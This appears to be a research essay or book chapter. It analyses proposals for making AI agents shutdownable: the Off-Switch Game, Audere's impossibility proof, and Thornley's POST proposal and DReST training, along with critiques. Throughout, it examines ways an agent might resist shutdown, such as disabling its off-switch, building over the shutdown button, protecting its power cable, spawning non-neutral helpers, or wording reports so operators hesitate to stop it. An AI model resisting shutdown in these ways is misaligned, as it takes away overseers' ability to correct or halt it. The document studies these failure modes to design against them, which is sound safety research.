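A designer can also give the agent a reason to want the human's decision, rather than cancelling its interest in shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It can act at once and bypass her, which includes disabling its off switch. It can tell her its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch it off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and switches the robot off otherwise.

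Suppose the robot thinks that U is 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7. Waiting is worth 9, because the human will block the action if it is harmful. The incentive to wait, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative, here 9 − 7 = 2. With a rational human,

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0)}

The first term is what the robot gains by waiting rather than switching itself off, and the second is what it gains by waiting rather than acting at once.

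The first part of the theorem is that Δ is never negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. The second part is that Δ is strictly positive if the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce the theorem by saying that the robot "will allow itself to be switched off", but only the second part supports this.

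If the robot is certain that U is 10, waiting and acting at once are both worth 10, so it has no incentive to keep the off switch. It can disable the switch with any probability and still be optimal. If its belief is correct, this does no harm, because a rational human would not have used the switch. But an off switch is most useful when the robot is confidently mistaken. If U is really −20, the human would want to switch the robot off, and the theorem does not guarantee that the switch still works.

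Later papers don't always distinguish the two parts of the theorem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the robot as having an incentive to wait whenever Δ ≥ 0, which includes the tie at Δ = 0. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that the robot will never disable the switch if the human is fully rational. In the original game, that conclusion also requires either that the robot is uncertain about the sign of U or that there is a rule for breaking ties.

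A small chance of human error breaks the tie in favour of bypassing the human. If the robot is certain that U is 10 and expects her to switch it off by mistake once in a thousand times, waiting is worth 9.99 and bypassing her is worth 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot certain of U finds waiting optimal if and only if the human is rational.

Real uncertainty gives the robot a margin in favour of waiting for the human, which indifference does not. In the example with a one in ten chance of harm, suppose the human decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether or not the action is harmful. Waiting is then worth 9(1 − *e*) − 2*e*, which exceeds the 7 from acting without waiting as long as *e* is below 2/11, or about 18%. But the margin shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it puts the chance of harm at one in a thousand, it will wait only for a human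 who errs less than about 0.2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also find that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is less useful, so designers can't simply keep it unsure.

The strict incentive also depends on what each side knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which a human wants to delete some files. Only she knows which version of an operating system she has, and only her AI assistant knows which version the deletion code works on. Always waiting for her decision isn't optimal for the assistant, even though she is rational and they want the same thing. The original result also applies only to a robot that already aims at the human's utility, and *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that getting a robot to do so is an open problem.

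### Why an agent can't be indifferent everywhere

Could a better correction term make the agent exactly indifferent in every situation, without the strange bets? Audere (2023), in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, proves that it could not, at least for an agent without circular preferences. The proof sets two conditions against each other. Let U be the utility function for the agent's ordinary goals:

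- Sane pure bets: if two actions make a press equally likely, the agent prefers the one with higher expected U.
- Weak indifference: if one action has higher expected U than another given a press, and also higher expected U given no press, the agent prefers it, however the two actions affect the chance of a press.

To show the conflict, Audere replaces the button press with a war between Northland and Southland, and the agent is supposed to be indifferent to who wins. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. A winning bet pays 1, and the courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits. He is also an eloquent pacifist who urges that country's king to surrender, which leaves the country with only a 10% chance of winning.

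| Courier goes to | Bet on | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

If the courier goes to Northland, sane pure bets requires the agent to prefer betting on Southland. Given that bet, weak indifference requires it to prefer sending him to Southland, which saves the fee whoever wins. Once he is going to Southland, sane pure bets requires it to prefer betting on Northland, and weak indifference then requires it to prefer sending him to Northland with that bet. This returns the agent to the first row, so the preferences form a cycle. Audere shows how to build a similar problem for any utility function that gives different values to at least two outcomes.

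Weak indifference doesn't itself require a tie. But suppose an agent is exactly indifferent between two actions whenever they have the same expected U given a press and the same expected U given no press. Audere shows that if such an agent also makes sane pure bets, it must satisfy weak indifference too, and its preferences will be circular. A designer who wants exact ties about the button in every situation therefore has to accept bad bets or circular preferences. Soares and colleagues' agent makes the bad bets. It will accept a bet that gains one paperclip if nobody presses the button and loses a million if somebody does, unless a press is certain.

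This doesn't rule out a workable agent, since a particular agent may never meet such a bet. Audere suggests looking for designs that break one of the conditions only in limited and harmless ways. It is also doubtful that a corrigible agent should always make sane pure bets. Suppose it could raise human intelligence either through careful trials or by releasing a virus that also makes people unwilling to shut it down. If the chance that someone presses the shutdown button is close to zero either way, the condition favours whichever method works faster, which may be the virus.

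In the courier problem, an agent that only maximises expected payoff is indifferent between the two actions worth 0.8. If it tosses a coin to choose, each country has an even chance of winning overall. But whichever way the coin lands, the country the courier visits will lose nine times in ten.

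## Proposals that require the agent to choose at random

Thornley's POST-Agents Proposal requires the agent to choose at random, which indifference schemes allow but do not require. Training rewards the agent for choosing at random between earlier and later shutdown, and Thornley argues that such an agent would not resist shutdown once deployed.

### Why Thornley wants incomplete preferences

Thornley presents the proposal as a backup. Ideally, developers would train agents always to do what we want, or at least to be reliably averse to resisting shutdown. He thinks both approaches might fail, partly because both depend on complicated facts about what people want. For instance, an agent that avoids an early shutdown is resisting if it does so by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying the user. Thornley looks for a condition that developers could train agents to meet without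 teaching them such distinctions.

His condition is about trajectories, which are roughly the possible lives of the agent. The length of a trajectory is the number of time steps before the agent shuts down. Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, has two parts:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

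Suppose an agent cares about paperclips. It prefers a one-day life with more paperclips to a one-day life with fewer, and it ranks ten-day lives the same way. But it has no preference between a one-day life with five paperclips and a ten-day life with a million. Thornley uses paperclips, the standard example of a goal nobody would want an AI to have, because he thinks POST should keep an agent shutdownable even if its goals are wrong.

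An agent with complete preferences can also lack a preference about when it shuts down, but only when its options are exactly tied, as at *c* = 10 in the Allow/Resist example. Thornley calls this a "knife edge", and any small change in payoffs would break the tie. Theorems by Soares and colleagues and by Thornley suggest that such ties will be rare. These theorems all assume complete preferences, so Thornley gives up that assumption.

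Preferential gaps are more robust than indifference, but a large enough change to one option can still overcome an everyday gap. Thornley writes that he would prefer the pistachio if the ice cream shop put raisins in the mint. POST requires that no improvement or worsening, however large, give the agent a preference between lives of different lengths, so the designer doesn't need a correction term to keep two values equal.

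### Preference as a pattern of choice

Thornley, Roman and colleagues turn this idea into something developers can train and measure in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025). They note that preferring X to Y might mean several things, such as feeling happier about X or judging X to be better. They use Thornley's behavioural definition, under which an agent lacks a preference between two options exactly when it would choose between them stochastically.

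They define preference this way because decision theorists often define it by behaviour, and because an agent's behaviour is what matters for the shutdown problem. They also think the definition fits how we talk about people. We tend to say that someone prefers X to Y if they choose X every time, and that they have no preference if they choose X 60% of the time.

The definition is less natural when an agent chooses the same option almost every time. Most of us would say that someone who drinks tea on 99 mornings out of 100 and coffee on the other prefers tea, but by this definition they have no preference. The definition requires only that the agent has some chance of choosing each option, so an agent lacks a preference whether it picks the longer life once in a million times or every time but one. If we know that an agent has no preference about the length of its life, we know that it will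 sometimes choose the longer one, but not how often.

A single choice also can't show whether a lack of preference is indifference or a gap, but a set of choices can. Suppose an agent collects coins and faces these pairs of options:

| Options | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Short life with one coin, long life with one coin | Chooses at random |
| Short life with one coin, long life with two coins | Chooses at random |
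| Long life with one coin, long life with two coins | Always takes two coins |

If the agent were indifferent in the first two rows, it would value each long life as much as the short one, and so would value the two long lives equally. But it always takes two coins over one, so there must be a gap.

Thornley and colleagues set up this kind of choice in gridworlds, which are small mazes that a simulated agent crosses one square at a time. In their main example, a run ends after four steps unless the agent steps on a "shutdown-delay button", which adds four more. The most valuable coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a four-step run and 3 in an eight-step run.

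They score an agent's policy in two ways. USEFULNESS measures how much of the available coin value the agent collects, given the length it has chosen:

USEFULNESS = Σ Pr(*L* = *l*) × E(*C* | *L* = *l*) / max E(*C* | *L* = *l*)

Here *L* is the length of the run and *C* is the value of the coins collected, with a small discount for coins collected later. The maximum is over all possible policies. NEUTRALITY measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the lengths:

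NEUTRALITY = −Σ Pr(*L* = *l*) log₂ Pr(*L* = *l*)

This is the Shannon entropy of the lengths, a standard measure of unpredictability. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 60:40 split 0.97, a 90:10 split 0.47 and a 99:1 split 0.08. All four splits satisfy the definition of lacking a preference, but only the even split gets the highest score. The requirement that the agent choose each length with probability one half therefore comes from this score and the reward that Thornley and colleagues designed to go with it.

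### How the DReST reward works

An ordinary reward for coins would teach the agent to press the button every time, since 3 is more than 2. Thornley and colleagues use a different reward, which they call Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. They call one run through the maze a mini-episode and group a series of runs through the same maze into a meta-episode. In mini-episode number *i*, a coin of value *c* earns the agent

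λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where

- *N* is the number of earlier mini-episodes in which the agent chose the length it has chosen now;
- *k* is the number of lengths available;
- *m* is the most coin value that the agent could have collected at this length;
- λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

If the agent had divided its earlier choices evenly, it would have chosen each length (*i* − 1)/*k* times by now. The exponent is the number of times it has already chosen the current length, minus this even share. Since λ is below 1, choosing an overused length earns less reward than the coins alone would give, and choosing an underused length earns more.

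Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the agent chose the short run in each of the first two mini-episodes. In the third, (*i* − 1)/*k* = 2/2 = 1. The agent has chosen the short run twice, so the factor for another short run is 0.9^(2 − 1) = 0.9. It has never chosen the long run, so the factor for that is 0.9^(0 − 1), or about 1.11. If it collects the best coin, it earns 0.9 for a short run and about 1.11 for a long one. A short run with a coin worth half the maximum earns it 0.45.

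Dividing by *m* means that the best coin counts as 1 whichever length the agent chooses. Without this step, the long run would yield 50% more reward than the short one before any discount, and the agent would favour it. Designers of a real-world agent won't know *m*. Thornley and colleagues reply that a rough estimate would be enough, because the discount can offset moderate differences, and that a lower λ would offset larger ones.

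### Why the agent must not remember

The discount encourages the agent to vary its choices, but an agent that remembered its last run could do this without randomising, by alternating. To prevent this, Thornley and colleagues make every mini-episode in a meta-episode look the same to the agent. It observes its own position and which coins and buttons are still there, but not how many runs it has made or how long they were, so it has to use the same probabilities every time.

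For example, if a meta-episode has two mini-episodes, λ = 0.9, and the agent always collects the best coin, it gets a reward of 1 in the first mini-episode. In the second, it gets about 0.949 if it chooses the same length again and about 1.054 if it chooses a different one.

| What the agent does | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the same length both times | 1.949 |
| Tosses a fair coin each time | 2.001 |
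| Changes length after the first run | 2.054 |

The agent does best by changing length, but that requires memory. If it has no memory and chooses the long run with probability *q* each time, its expected total is 1.949 + 0.211*q*(1 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 1/2.

Memory is more useful in longer meta-episodes. For the 64 mini-episodes that Thornley and colleagues used, the formula gives a reward of about 102 to an agent that counts its runs and makes 32 short ones, then 32 long ones. An agent that tosses a fair coin each time would earn about 67. If the agent unintentionally retained memory between mini-episodes during training, the reward would favour a fixed pattern in which it chose the longer life at predictable times.

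DReST also favours a stochastic policy over a mixed one. An agent that tossed a coin once before the first run and stuck with the result would choose the same length both times and earn 1.949. The agent would also have to remember the result from one run to the next, which the design rules out.

Ties in indifference schemes leave open how likely the agent is to resist. DReST instead discounts the reward for a choice the more often the agent makes it. This keeps the agent choosing each option equally often, much as an opponent does in matching pennies.

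### The theorem, and where it fails

Thornley and colleagues state a theorem that every policy that maximises this reward in expectation is maximally USEFUL and maximally NEUTRAL in any meta-episode of more than one mini-episode. If the theorem is right, it is stronger than the usual no-incentive result, because it covers every optimal policy and gives the probability of each length, 1/*k*.

The part about USEFULNESS holds because the discount factor is always positive. Whatever length the agent chooses, it earns more reward by collecting more of the coins available at that length.

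The part about NEUTRALITY holds in the two-run example, but not in every meta-episode. The proof starts with a policy that favours one length and evens out the probabilities one mini-episode at a time. One step of the proof is that this never reduces the rewards in later mini-episodes, but it can. If an agent neglects a length for long enough, the factor for that length becomes very large, and an agent that favours one length is more likely to build up such a large factor.

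In an extreme case with λ = 0.01, two lengths and five mini-episodes, the agent earns more on average by favouring one length than by tossing a fair coin. If it chooses one length four times and then the other, the reward in the last mini-episode is multiplied by 0.01^(0 − 2) = 10,000, which makes it far larger than the other rewards. The chance of this sequence is 6.25% with a fair coin and 8.3% if the agent chooses one of the lengths 80% of the time. Over the whole meta-episode, the fair coin earns about 811 on average and the 80:20 split about 973.

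The same thing happens, much more mildly, with the values in Thornley and colleagues' main example, λ = 0.9 and 64 mini-episodes. The best policy for an agent without memory is to choose one length about 68% of the time and the other about 32%. This earns about 67.6, compared with 66.9 for an even split. The reward doesn't determine which length the agent should favour, so a perfect maximiser might choose the longer one either about a third or about two-thirds of the time.

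This may not matter much in practice. The lopsided policy gains only about 1%, and the agents that Thornley and colleagues trained in this maze ended up close to an even split. We also have reason to expect an even split from an agent that learns only from the reward of its current run. The length it has been choosing less often gives more reward on average in that run, so learning pushes it back towards one half. But an agent that considered how its choices affect later rewards could learn the lopsided policy.

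### A direct choice about shutdown

Suppose a trained agent gets a shutdown request and is certain what follows from each option. If it allows shutdown, its life ends today. If it resists, it will run for exactly ten more days. These are lives of different lengths, so an agent that chooses between such lives with equal probability will resist about half the time.

Thornley and colleagues accept that an agent that saw its options this way would choose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown, which they say "would be a bad result". They argue that capable agents in the real world will never be certain how long they will run, so these agents will choose between lotteries over lengths, and that POST together with further conditions will then lead them to allow shutdown. If that argument fails, the proposal would produce agents that often resist.

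Penalising resistance doesn't help in the direct choice, although a small penalty was enough to make Soares and colleagues' indifferent agent leave the wire alone. Suppose that by resisting, our agent loses nine-tenths of the paperclips it could have made in the extra ten days. Its longer life is now much worse than before, but under POST it still has no preference between that life and the shorter one, so it still chooses at random. The robustness that stops small incentives from tipping the agent's choice also stops a penalty from making it reliably choose Allow. The DReST reward has the same feature, since it compares the agent's coins only with what was possible at the length it chose. If every long run yields fewer coins, *m* falls too, and the best long run still counts as 1.

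The probability of resisting can also be higher than one half. Suppose that allowing shutdown leads to the shortest life and that different ways of resisting lead to three different longer lives. A maximally NEUTRAL agent chooses each of the four lengths with probability 1/4, so it resists 75% of the time. (Only the number of lengths matters. If nine ways of resisting all led to the same length, they would count once, whereas under the entropy bonus described earlier they would count nine times.)

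The reward also does not depend on whether anybody wants the agent to keep running. In the gridworlds, pressing the delay button does not go against anyone's wishes. But the formula would treat a robot that works an extra week at its owner's request the same as one that gets the extra week by disabling its off-switch. This is because POST refers to the length of the agent's life and not to human wishes, which is also what makes it simple.

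### Why not train the agent never to press the button?

Thornley and colleagues reject the obvious alternative of training the agent never to press the delay button because, on their definition, an agent that never presses it prefers the shorter life. A capable agent with that preference might make sacrifices to be shut down sooner. This would make it less useful, and it could behave badly on purpose to get itself shut down. Thornley and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers disagree and have proposed agents whose goal is to be shut down.

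This is a reason to avoid a probability of exactly 0, but it doesn't support one half over, say, 1%. An agent that presses the button one time in a hundred still lacks a preference on their definition, and in a direct choice it would resist far less often than an agent with an even split. This agent's NEUTRALITY score is only 0.08, but the designers chose how to calculate that score. Thornley and colleagues think that an agent whose probabilities are "not-too-biased" would plausibly still refuse to give anything up for a longer or shorter life, so their case for safety doesn't depend on an even split, though it isn't clear that it would extend to 99:1.

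A small target would also be harder to check. An agent that presses the button 1% of the time has about a 37% chance of not pressing it at all in a hundred runs, so a tester could mistake it for an agent that never does. With an even split, a handful of runs will usually show that the agent chooses both lengths. The even split makes the training easier to verify, but it doesn't make the agent any less likely to resist in a direct choice.

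### The cost of ignoring longer lives

Thorstad objects to the even split for the opposite reason. He thinks an agent should often choose the longer life. He is criticising *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), which extends DReST training to more complex learning agents and to language models.

Thorstad compares a maximally USEFUL and NEUTRAL agent to someone who reasons badly about tax. This person argues that they will either go to jail for not paying or they won't, and that they would be better off with the money in either case, so they shouldn't pay. They overlook that paying makes jail less likely. In Thorstad's view, the agent makes a similar mistake. It collects as many coins as it can for each length of life, but ignores that it could choose a longer life and collect more.

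In Thorstad's example, a run lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to add three more. An ordinary agent learns to press the button so that it has time to collect both coins in the maze. An agent trained with DReST presses it only about half the time, and otherwise collects what it can in two steps. Both agents are maximally USEFUL, because the score compares each run only with other runs of the same length. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit, since the agent forgoes the longer run half the time however many coins it could collect there.

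The randomising agent can lose any number of coins, but only a limited share of the total. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 1,000, the ordinary agent gets 1,000, while an agent that chooses each length with equal probability gets 500.5 on average. With two lengths, this average is always at least half the maximum. With more lengths, the share can be smaller. If only one of ten lengths gives access to the coins, the agent gets about a tenth of them on average.

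According to Thorstad, Cullen and colleagues are aware of the problem and note that the expected number of coins captures usefulness in the ordinary sense better than USEFULNESS does. Thornley and colleagues explain that they don't score agents by expected coins because, in their maze, an agent that always chose the longer run would then get the best score, and a capable agent with a fixed preference for longer lives might resist shutdown. So the two sides largely agree that the training reduces performance somewhat. Thorstad doubts that this loss is worth accepting, because he thinks the existing arguments don't show that capable agents would be hard to shut down in the cases that matter most.

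The even split is a poor compromise between these concerns. An owner who wants the agent to keep working wants it to choose the longer life every time, while an operator who has asked it to stop wants it never to do so. An agent that could tell these situations apart could satisfy both. But it would have to learn which extensions of its life people want, and Thornley turned to POST to avoid relying on such learning.

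## The argument that such agents will still always allow shutdown

Thornley replies to the worry about random resistance by arguing that capable agents never face a direct choice between a shorter and a longer life, because every action gives them some chance of each length. He argues that a POST-agent will then always allow shutdown, provided that resisting has some downside for it. If he is right, the agent strictly prefers to allow shutdown, which guarantees its behaviour in a way that a no-incentive condition alone does not.

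### Choosing between lotteries

A lottery is a probability distribution over the trajectories that an action may lead to. Thornley calls two lotteries same-length if they give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths, however much those probabilities differ. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of running for one step and a 1% chance of running for two if it allows shutdown, and the reverse if it resists. The two lotteries are same-length because each includes both lengths, even though allowing shutdown nearly always leads to the shorter trajectory.

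Thornley thinks competent agents will always be choosing between same-length lotteries. Suppose instead that an agent is certain that if it allows shutdown, it won't keep running for another ten days. An agent that updates its beliefs by standard conditioning on its evidence can never raise a probability from zero. Once it had allowed shutdown, it would therefore remain certain that it wouldn't run that long, whatever it observed, and it might accept a bet that loses everything if it does run for ten days and gains nothing otherwise. Thornley concludes that such an agent would not be competent.

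This is a good argument that an ideal agent would never use a probability of exactly zero. But real agents may well round a one in a billion chance down to zero, since nobody offers them such bets in their ordinary work. This rounding can change whether a POST-agent always allows shutdown. Suppose the agent would lose one paperclip by resisting, and it assigns a one in a billion chance to allowing shutdown leading to the longer life, and the same chance to resisting leading to the shorter one. Thornley's argument implies that it always allows shutdown. But if it rounds both chances to zero, it treats the options as two lives of different lengths and chooses between them at random.

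An agent that rounds only one of the two chances would also choose at random. If it is certain that allowing shutdown leads to the shorter life, but thinks that resisting might fail, the two lotteries share only one length. Thornley argues that a POST-agent has no preference between such lotteries either, because otherwise its preferences would be circular, given a further assumption about which preferences of this kind it would have.

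### Paying to change the odds

Thornley next considers what an agent will pay for. Imagine an ice cream shop where the spin of a wheel decides your flavour, and you have no preference between any of the flavours. The seller offers to bias the wheel towards a flavour of your choice for a dollar. Thornley claims that you would reliably refuse, since you would be paying to make one flavour more likely than others that you don't rank below it.

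He expects competent agents to satisfy a general version of this, which he calls If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. If an agent has no preference between the possible results of a lottery, it will not accept a worse version of any of those results to change their probabilities.

For an agent that is indifferent between the flavours, this follows from expected utility theory. If every flavour is worth 5, a spin is worth 5 however the seller biases the wheel, so a bribe only leaves the agent worse off. For an agent with preferential gaps, it is a separate assumption, and some agents with gaps violate it. Suppose there are only two possible lengths of life, and an agent has two rankings of its options. One puts longer lives first and the other puts shorter lives first, and both use the number of paperclips to break ties. The agent prefers an option only if it is higher in both rankings,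 which is a common way to model incomplete preferences, and otherwise chooses at random. This agent satisfies POST, because the two rankings put lives of the same length in the same order and lives of different lengths in opposite orders. But if it can give up a paperclip to make the longer life more likely, that option is higher in one ranking and lower in the other, so the agent will sometimes give up the paperclip to resist shutdown even though it satisfies POST.

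Thornley gives two reasons to expect agents to refuse such payments. One is that paying would be strange. Suppose that on Mondays you can pick a flavour or spin the wheel, and you are willing to spin. If you then bribe the seller on Tuesdays, when everyone has to spin, it is hard to see what you are trying to achieve.

The other reason is that training will discourage it. A coffee-fetching robot may choose at random between two identical cups, and its user won't mind. But if a barista is going to hand over one of the cups at random, bribing him to favour the right-hand one would waste the user's money, so training will teach the robot not to do so. Thornley generalises that if a trained agent chooses at random between two options, its user probably has no preference between them either, and so wouldn't want the agent to pay to change their probabilities.

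That generalisation is doubtful when the options differ in how long the agent runs. The agent chooses at random between these options because DReST rewarded it for doing so, but its user may care a great deal how long it runs. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can work, which earns its user $1 and leaves a 1% chance of shutdown at the next step, or steal, which earns $2 and makes the chance of shutdown 99%. If it is still running at the next step, it earns another $100. The user can expect $100 if the agent works and $3 if it steals, and so would want the agent to give up a dollar to keep running. An agent that never gives up money to change how long it runs will steal. Training it to maximise the user's bank balance would push it towards giving up the dollar.

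Thornley accepts this recklessness as a drawback of the proposal and argues in an earlier essay that it is unavoidable. Suppose the same agent could keep its $2 and face a 99% chance of shutdown, or spend $1 on disabling the shutdown button and reduce the chance to 1%. In terms of money and length of life, this is the same choice as before. If the agent cares about nothing else and is willing to give up a dollar in the first case, it will disable the button in the second. Thornley's remedy for the stealing is to shut the agent down, which it won't resist, and retrain it to dislike stealing.

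### Why a neutral agent allows shutdown

POST and the aversion to costly shifts together imply a condition that Thornley calls Neutrality, which is roughly that the agent never pays a cost to shift probability between lengths. More exactly, it always chooses lottery X over lottery Y if

1. X and Y are same-length;
2. for at least one length, it prefers what X gives it at that length to what Y gives it;
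3. for every other length, it either prefers what X gives it or is indifferent.

(This is different from the NEUTRALITY score used in training.) The proof divides each lottery into parts, one for each length of life. A POST-agent has no preference between lives of different lengths, and Thornley assumes that an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. So the agent has no preference between the parts, and Y is a costly shift of probability among them.

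His main example is an agent that cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip in the first step, and two more in the second step if it is still running. Resisting uses up the first step, so the agent makes nothing then, but it will probably still be running in the second.

| | Short life | Long life | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
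| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists, since Resist has an expected total of 1.8 and Allow has 1.2. But Allow yields one more paperclip than Resist in both the short life and the long life. Resist has the higher expected total only because it makes the long life more likely, which a neutral agent ignores. So a neutral agent always chooses Allow.

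Thornley adds two conditions to extend this argument beyond one example. Resisting Shutdown is Costly, or ReSIC, holds in a situation if, for every available way of resisting, Neutrality would require the agent to choose some way of allowing shutdown over it. Under Maximality, an agent with more than two options never chooses one if it prefers another available option, and it chooses at random among the options that remain. Given Neutrality, Maximality and ReSIC, for every way of resisting, the agent prefers some way of allowing shutdown, so it never resists.

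One objection is that comparing options length by length is a known way to reason badly. Thornley discusses a case from the philosopher James Joyce in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether you come back to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, you will wish you had kept the $10. But you should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thorstad's comparison with the tax-dodger has the same structure. Thornley replies that you should pay because you would rather have an intact windscreen and $10 less than a smashed one and $10 more. The POST-agent has no such preference, since it doesn't prefer a long life with two paperclips to a short life with one. This is a fair defence of the agent's consistency, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's complaint that we lose something by building agents with such preferences.

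### When resisting costs nothing

Suppose the agent in the paperclip example can resist without giving up the first paperclip. Resist and Allow then both give one paperclip in the short life and three in the long life, and they differ only in how likely each length is. Neutrality applies only if one option is better at some length, so it no longer requires the agent to choose Allow.

Thornley's other conditions don't guarantee that the agent allows shutdown. He notes that, given a natural extra assumption, shifting probability between lengths neither improves nor worsens a lottery for such an agent. So the agent has no preference between Allow and Resist here, and by Maximality it chooses between them at random. The conditions imply that it will sometimes resist, but they don't determine how often.

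If resisting instead gained the agent even a thousandth of a paperclip at each length, it would always resist, just as Soares and colleagues' indifferent agent always cuts the wire if that helps its work. Thornley's agent is sturdier in one respect, because a neutral agent would still give up the second step to save one paperclip now even if that step became worth 2,000 paperclips instead of two, and nobody would have to recalculate a correction term. But its behaviour still depends on whether a side effect of resisting is slightly good or slightly bad for its goal.

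ReSIC also has to hold for every way of resisting available to the agent. If 999 ways of resisting are costly and one is not, the agent will never choose any of the 999 but will sometimes choose the other one. A more capable agent can think of more ways to resist, and is more likely to find one that isn't costly. For example, an assistant writing a progress report could choose between two sentences that are equally long and equally useful for its task, one of which makes its operators less inclined to stop it.

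An agent with no preference about how long it runs doesn't look for such sentences, and over a long series of reports it may hasten shutdown about as often as it delays it. This is less reassuring if a single act of resistance can't be undone. An agent that has a 10% chance of permanently disabling its off-switch at each free opportunity has a 65% chance of having done so after ten, and a 99.5% chance after fifty.

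### How often resisting is free

Thornley thinks that ReSIC is almost always true. Resisting takes at least a little time, energy or computing power, and the agent usually can't also spend those resources directly on its goals. In his earlier essay, he used the same argument about resources to make the stronger claim that there is always some way of not resisting that is better in this sense.

But using up resources gives the agent a reason not to resist shutdown only if it had a better use for them. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible always has one. An agent that has finished its work and is waiting for instructions may not, so it may lose nothing by its own measure if it disables its off-switch while idle. The argument therefore works better for agents with insatiable goals than for agents with modest goals, which we might have expected to be safer.

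People can give agents further reasons not to resist. Thornley suggests making resistance use up resources, training agents to dislike it, and pledging to stop supporting or trading with agents that resist. A trained aversion might be too weak or inconsistent to stop an agent that badly wants to keep running, but a neutral agent has no such wish, so even a slight aversion is enough if nothing else favours resisting. Thorstad thinks many agents would have such an aversion anyway. He compares them to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting off the street but drops it when asked. An agent that cares at all about human wishes will prefer a history in which it complies with a request to stop over one in which it evades the request. If so, resisting is worse whatever the length of the history, and ReSIC holds even for an agent with time to spare.

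Thornley discusses some situations in which ReSIC is false. In one, an agent that cares only about paperclips builds a factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. Building there diverts no resources from making paperclips, so a neutral agent will do it. He replies that this resistance is accidental. The agent would have left the button alone if the button had been somewhere else, so people can install several shutdown mechanisms that the agent is very unlikely to block by chance.

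Having several shutdown mechanisms works if they fail independently. If each project has an independent 1% chance of blocking each of three mechanisms, about one project in a million will block all three. But if all three rely on the same power line and the agent diverts the power to its factory, having three is no better than having one.

The agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley replies that the easiest way to make a capable helper is for the agent to copy itself, and the copy will be neutral too. To make an equally capable helper that isn't neutral, the agent would probably have to set up its own training process, which people could watch for. This reply is less reassuring if the agent can hire existing systems that nobody trained to be neutral.

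A different gap comes from how Thornley defines shutdown. He wants a neutral robot to avoid being hit by cars, so he suggests counting only the arrival of a specific signal as shutdown. Suppose the signal will certainly arrive after four steps, and a rubbish-collecting robot gets a utility of 1 for each step it works. If it crosses a busy road now, it has an even chance of working all four steps or none, for an expected utility of 2. If it waits for the traffic to clear, it loses one step and gets 3. The signal arrives at the same time whether or not a car has hit the robot, so both options lead to lives of the same length, and the robot is free to prefer waiting.

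By the same reasoning, the robot would treat an operator who pulls out its power cable without sending the signal the way it treats a car. The robot may do better by protecting the cable, and Neutrality won't prevent this. Developers would have to train the agent to treat every method people might use to stop it as shutdown.

### When surviving is evidence of power

In the most serious exception, Thornley supposes that the paperclip agent is unsure how powerful it is. If it resists and is still running in the second step, it will take this as a sign that it is powerful and expect to make ten paperclips in that step instead of two. Allow gives 1 paperclip in the short life and 3 in the long life, as before, while Resist now gives 0 and 10. Allow is better in the short life and Resist is better in the long life, so Neutrality doesn't apply, and Thornley concludes that neutral agents may resist.

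A stronger conclusion follows from the condition that he introduces to make neutral agents useful. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. Each option is better at one of the two lengths, so Neutrality leaves the choice open even if early shutdown is very unlikely. Thornley therefore extends Neutrality to a condition that he calls Neutrality+, which he derives with a few further assumptions. For each option, the agent adds up the expected utilities at every length, ignoring how likely each length is, and chooses the option with the highest sum:

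Σ *u*ₗ(*X*ₗ)

where *X*ₗ is what lottery *X* gives the agent if its life has length *l*, and *u*ₗ is its utility function for lives of that length. If a dollar counts equally at each length, taking the dollar now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent always invests.

For the agent that treats survival as evidence of power, Allow scores 1 + 3 = 4 and Resist scores 0 + 10 = 10 if a paperclip counts equally at each length. Such an agent will therefore resist every time if it satisfies Neutrality+.

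Thornley describes a way to train the relative scales of the utility functions, so designers can choose how much each length counts. Let *w* be the weight of a paperclip in the short life relative to one in the long life. Allow then scores *w* + 3 and Resist scores 10, so the agent allows shutdown only if *w* is above 7. An agent with such a weight acts as though it had more than a 7 in 8 chance of the short life, whatever it did. But the agent in the investment example invests only if *w* is below 2, so no single weight gives the behaviour we want in both cases.

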